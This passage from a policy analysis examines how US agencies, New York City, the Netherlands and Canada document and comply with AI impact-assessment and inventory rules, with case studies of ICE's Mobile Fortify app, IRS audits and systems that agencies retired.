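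Ending a system also has drawbacks. The court noted that when the Social Insurance Bank stopped using a tool for detecting misuse of personal care budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings.

### Signs of a weak file

An auditor with thirty files and time to examine only three closely needs a quick way to choose. The following signs are reasons to look further at a file, though each can have an innocent explanation.

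| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Identical wording in the assessments of different systems | The systems come from the same vendor or share a platform | Ask for a harm or limitation that applies to only one of them |
| No failed tests | The system is simple, or the office tested it only once | Compare the provider's count of scoring requests with the log |
| No model version | The provider doesn't disclose version numbers | Send logged inputs again and compare the scores |
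| Results without counts | Someone shortened the summary | Ask for the number of cases, errors and exclusions |

Identical wording in two systems' assessments is most suspicious in the entries on harm. The systems can have the same security controls, but a model that delays benefit payments and one that sorts job applications shouldn't have the same list of people at risk. A file that records no failed tests is more suspicious if the office has changed the model several times, because something must have prompted the changes.

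An accuracy of 95 per cent reported without counts could mean 19 correct answers out of 20 or 19,000 out of 20,000. Even without seeing the log, an auditor can sometimes show that a figure is wrong. If an office reports a 4.7 per cent error rate for a group of 60 people, either the percentage or the group size is wrong, because two errors would be 3.3 per cent and three would be 5 per cent.

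## What public records show about compliance

An inspector general can demand an agency's whole file on an AI system, but most people can see only the agency's public inventory. Each inventory lists the agency's uses of AI, and the better ones also have fields on the required safeguards. OMB gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to apply those safeguards to high-impact systems or stop using the systems. The inventories from that spring and summer are therefore the best public evidence of what the agencies did.

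### Results at the April deadline

FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had complied and looked at the inventories they had posted.

| Agency | What it reported | What was missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | All nine safeguard fields filled in for 90 deployed systems; four others retired or moved back to pre-deployment | The evidence behind the answers |
| Labor | One high-impact system, which removes personal information; all safeguards in place | Which systems it had paused or discontinued |
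| NASA | One high-impact system, with safeguards in place | Independent review not completed; monitoring protocols unfinished |
| State | Two systems with some safeguards; a third, once a pilot, retired | An appeal process for either system |
| Environmental Protection Agency | One deployed high-impact system | Some safeguards unfinished |
| General Services Administration | No system stopped for non-compliance | Risk levels, which its inventory leaves out |
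| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | No high-impact systems | Whether they had screened their systems properly |
| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | No updated inventory and no reply | Almost everything |

A NASA spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's one system had the proper guardrails, but NASA's inventory listed two of them as unfinished. Under M-25-21, an agency must stop using a system with unfinished guardrails unless it has a waiver.

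The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had the best excuse for its silence, since a partial government shutdown had limited its work for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, rejected this excuse because agencies had known about the deadline for a year. They had even longer to prepare, as M-24-10 had required similar safeguards since March 2024.

Veterans Affairs had the best reported compliance. Its 90 systems include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams, and each system has nine fields, for a total of 810 answers. A filled-in field shows that an official was willing to state publicly that the agency had done something, which gives auditors and journalists a claim to check. It doesn't show how many cases the agency tested, how often the system was wrong, or whether the existing process was better. The benefits office could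 truthfully report that it had completed its testing after trying the model on only 1,000 applications, even though a test of that size had a one in four chance of detecting the gap between groups A and B.

### Homeland Security's late update

DHS posted its update in late July, almost four months after the deadline. FedScoop found that the department had more than 50 high-impact systems at various stages and had now filled in most of the safeguard fields. Either DHS had applied the safeguards by April without publishing them, or it had run some of these systems for months when it should have switched them off. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said people should have "pretty big questions" about that period.

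Some of the corrections in July also revealed errors in the January inventory. ICE had listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as not yet deployed, but the new entry gave June 2025 as its start date. The Coast Guard had listed a camera system that looks for people in the water as a pilot, although it had been operational since September 2024. These errors matter because either label can excuse an agency from safeguards.

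An inventory can also omit AI systems or include systems that aren't AI. According to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found in 2025 that the department's inventory had at first omitted 66 uses, including ICE's face recognition system. A year earlier, GAO had examined the inventory's two cybersecurity entries and found that one wasn't AI.

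### What inspectors found behind the entries

The inspector general who oversees the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) came closest to testing the entries. Auditors looked for records of data checks in the impact assessments for high-impact AI. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that one of five cases had documents describing the testing procedures, and the other four had no testing documentation.

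IRS staff told the auditors that they had done the checks, and they may well have. Their managers agreed that better records would probably improve decisions about risk, but hadn't made them a priority. Without better records, nobody can tell how carefully the checks were done. Five cases are too few for a precise estimate. If they were a random sample, the true share without documentation could be from about 38 to 96 per cent.

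The IRS also promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact systems by November 2026, seven months after the deadline. Unless it had waivers, it was therefore violating OMB's rule by using at least some of those systems.

In March, GAO had already found gaps in the IRS inventory. Its report, *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026), counted 126 active AI uses in June 2025. Of these, 65 were exempt from public reporting because they were too sensitive or were research projects, so even a complete public inventory would have listed fewer than half.

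An agency's report that it has no high-impact systems also needs checking. The Small Business Administration reported none in April. Its inspector general concluded in September that the agency needed better classifications of high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The agency may still have none, but its April report is weak evidence of that.

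### Mobile Fortify

ICE officers use Mobile Fortify, a phone app, to identify people in the field. An officer photographs someone's face, fingerprints or identity document, and the app sends the image to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which runs the matching software. Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight* explains that the app searches for the face first and uses fingerprints if it finds no match. The officer gets back possible matches, which can include a person's name, date of birth, family relationships and possible citizenship status.

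The app went into use on 20 May 2025. Eight months later, in January 2026, ICE's entry in DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* classed it as deployed and high-impact, and gave the following answers:

| Safeguard | ICE's answer |
|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | In progress |
| Impact assessment | In progress |
| Independent review | In progress |
| Monitoring protocols | In progress |
| Fail-safe | In progress |
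| Appeal process | In progress |
| Potential impacts | To be identified during the impact assessment |

These answers didn't in themselves break M-25-21, because the deadline was still two months away. But pre-deployment testing is meant to find problems before they affect anyone, and it can't do that if it is unfinished eight months after deployment. ICE also stated that it hadn't trained, tested or evaluated the matching models, and it referred readers to CBP's separate entry. Even if CBP has tested the models on photographs taken in the street, those tests wouldn't show how ICE officers respond to a match.

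The government argues that officers often have to confirm someone's identity with little information and several separate databases, and that the app makes this faster. It has also argued that existing privacy documents cover the app. That claim comes from a privacy threshold analysis, a short document that officials use to decide whether a system needs a full privacy impact assessment. EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation, dates the analysis to 12 May 2025, eight days before launch, while Biometric Update dates it to February.

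In the analysis, the privacy officers of both agencies found that the app required a privacy impact assessment but decided that "existing privacy documentation is sufficient". They cited, among other documents, a 2019 assessment of an ICE enforcement database. EPIC and 24 other organisations objected in a letter to DHS that the 2019 assessment covers people under investigation or subject to removal, whereas officers can point the app at anyone. People can't refuse a scan, and CBP keeps the photographs for 15 years, including those of US citizens and, according to Biometric Update, those that produce no match.

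The critics have the better argument, because although an older assessment can reasonably cover a database that hasn't changed, an assessment of records on known suspects doesn't address the risks of scanning strangers. Even if the privacy officers were right, the app would still need an AI impact assessment. EPIC cites a report that ICE wrongly concluded from biometric confirmation that a US citizen could be deported. EPIC also says ICE officers can apparently treat a match as definitive despite contrary evidence, while CBP checks identity documents if there is a problem with a match.

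FedScoop's article on the July update doesn't mention any change to the Mobile Fortify entry. DHS filled in most of its safeguard fields that month, so it may have filled in Mobile Fortify's too, but that wouldn't show when ICE finished the work or what it found. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's own minimal transparency standards.

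Cox (2026), in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reported in June that ICE planned to give potentially more than a thousand agencies a face recognition app that verifies immigration status. Anderson (2026), in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, reported that some local police already have access to such an app. A test with ICE officers would be poor evidence of how well local police use it, because local police have different training and stop different people.

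### New York, the Netherlands and Canada

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that screen candidates with automated tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates, but the law doesn't require them to do anything about a bad result.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for these documents as a job applicant would. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit (4.6 per cent) and 13 had posted a notice (3.3 per cent). The other 373 employers without an audit did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion, which employers judge for themselves. The researchers call the absence of these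 documents "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt.

The city's own enforcement didn't resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had received only two complaints in two years, but this doesn't show that employers were complying, because 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the right office.

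For its 2024 count, the Dutch Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their AI systems and found 433, including experiments. Many had no risk assessment, and only 5 per cent were in the public algorithm register. For 35 per cent of the systems in use, the organisations didn't know whether the system was performing as expected. An impact assessment would have required them to write down an expected benefit, which might have made performance easier to judge.

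Canada publishes its completed assessments, but there are few of them. When researchers at Western University in Ontario released a register of 303 government AI tools in April 2024, the federal portal had only 18 assessments. The directive excludes older systems and those that play no part in decisions about clients, so the difference of 285 isn't a count of violations. As in New York, the public can't tell how much of the gap those exclusions explain.

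### The argument that assessments change little

Critics can build a strong case from these records, because a US agency that wants to use a system also decides whether the rules cover it, assesses it, chooses the reviewer and accepts the risk. In January, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), DHS had 51 active high-impact systems and another 46 that it had presumed to be high-impact but then exempted. One of the 46 was ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps immigration officers extract information from records such as warrants. An address can determine which homes officers visit, but DHS reasoned that ELITE only produces standardised addresses and that these are not a principal basis for any decision.

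The problem predates the current administration. *Five Findings from an Analysis* (Shah, 2025) describes how DHS often certified its own compliance with the 2024 rules, sought extensions for several surveillance tools, and relied on a civil rights office that had no power to enforce its advice. Shah runs Just Futures Law, which campaigns against these systems, so she isn't neutral, but her complaints about blank inventory fields match what others have found. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify completion of fewer than 40 per cent of the actions that the main federal AI policies required of agencies.

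Assessments do little for people who are harmed. Friedler and Selbst read the 2025 removal of notice and opt-out rights as a shift from individual redress to managing overall risk. If Mobile Fortify misidentifies someone, she could be detained before anyone tells her how to appeal, and as of January ICE had not set up an appeal process.

In an early proposal for these assessments, Reisman, Schultz, Crawford and Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a research group, recommended in 2018 that agencies publish their self-assessments, invite public comments, give outside researchers access to the systems and let affected people challenge the results. M-25-21 requires the self-assessment but much less of the rest.

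### The argument that they cost too much

The opposite complaint is that the rules use up scarce staff and delay useful systems. GAO found that staff cuts had left the IRS without enough skilled people to support or develop AI. Langevin worries about small agencies such as the one that supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, which was still writing its waiver procedures. If an agency has one employee who understands machine learning, filling out forms leaves her less time for testing.

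Delay can also hurt people. Veterans Affairs uses the REACH VET program to identify veterans at high risk of suicide so that clinicians can contact them. If a review had held up a good version of that program for six months, some veterans might not have got a call in time. The benefits office can also estimate the effect of a delay. Without address history, its model should find 140 more errors a year than caseworkers do and lead to 140 fewer needless investigations, so a six-month delay would mean about 70 more missed errors and 70 more needless investigations.

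But the office has that version only because a reviewer objected to the first one. Using the original model for six months would have led to about 50 more needless investigations in group B. The overall burden of review therefore depends on how often reviews find problems that serious. Public inventories are little help in estimating this, because they record that an agency completed a review but usually not what the review changed or how long it took.

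Lack of staff also can't fully explain which departments missed the April deadline. Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice and Transportation all missed it despite their size, while Veterans Affairs filled in the fields for 90 systems on time. Priorities probably mattered as well as resources.

### What defenders can answer

Friedler and Selbst give practical reasons for leaving so much to agencies. Federal agencies reported more than two thousand uses of AI in 2024, and OMB has a single technical office to oversee them. Its staff can't be experts in every field involved, which range from suicide prevention to the Interior Department's detection of invasive bullfrogs. OMB therefore requires steps that a non-specialist can check, such as whether an agency has completed an independent review, and leaves judgements about the results to people who know the field.

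This explains why the rules focus on procedure, but it doesn't show that the procedure works. OMB could still defer to agencies while asking them all for a few numbers defined the same way, such as how many cases an agency tested, how many it excluded and when it finished. OMB wouldn't need expertise in each agency's field to ask for these.

Friedler and Selbst are more convincing on the choice of risks. The voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lets an organisation decide how much risk it will tolerate, so one with a high tolerance can follow the framework while doing almost nothing. OMB lists the effects that agencies must manage and tells them to stop using the AI if they can't. That rule survived the change of president in 2025, when OMB could easily have dropped the safeguards if they were as unworkable as some opponents suggest. Friedler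 and Selbst admit, though, that some of the continuity may have come from keeping the same staff and not wanting to start again.

They also point to a change that weakens the assessment as a check on whether to use AI at all. In 2024, an agency that couldn't measure the benefit had to show that AI was better suited to the task than "alternative strategies". The 2025 memo dropped that requirement, so an agency only has to improve on its existing process, even if that process is poor.

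Selbst argued in a 2021 article that impact assessments should make organisations think about harm early enough to change a system, and should leave records from which others can learn how to regulate. The inventories have served the second purpose to some extent. FedScoop could compare the January and July versions and see which systems DHS had downgraded, which would have been impossible without a duty to publish. Whether they serve the first purpose depends on what agencies did with the systems.

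### Systems that agencies stopped

Several systems did disappear around the two deadlines, although it is often unclear why.

| System | What happened | Link to the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| DHS tools for analysing asylum claims and predicting approval of one type of immigration application | Shut down by the end of 2024 | Coincided with the first deadline; Shah credits pressure from civil rights groups |
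| Four Veterans Affairs systems | Retired or moved back to pre-deployment by April 2026 | The change exempted them from the safeguards |
| Labor Department systems that didn't meet the standards | Paused or discontinued by April 2026 | Direct, according to the department, but it didn't name any |
| ICE's Hurricane Score, which rated how likely someone was to abscond | Retired between January and July 2026 | Unknown |
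| ICE's tool for screening résumés | Retired between January and July 2026 | Unknown |

The Labor Department makes the clearest claim that the rule itself stopped a system, but nobody can check that claim without knowing which systems the department means. Comparing its earlier and later inventories doesn't help much, because the earlier one didn't give risk levels.

ICE had used Hurricane Score since February 2019 to score people with pending immigration cases from one to five. ICE kept using it past the 2024 deadline, then retired it in the months around the second deadline. The assessment may have revealed a problem, or ICE may no longer have needed the tool. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution guessed that it hadn't helped in the way ICE intended.

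The résumé tool lasted only a few months. ICE began using it in January 2026, while the testing and impact assessment were still in progress. That month, NBC News reported that an error in an AI screening tool had sent untrained recruits to ICE offices, though it isn't clear whether this was the same tool. If it was, testing it on a few hundred old applications might have caught the error before anyone relied on the results.

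Amsterdam's welfare model is still better evidence that testing can stop a system, because the city measured the problem in a live pilot and the responsible official explained the decision publicly. A US agency could provide similar evidence by adding one sentence to each retired system's inventory entry saying what the agency found and when.
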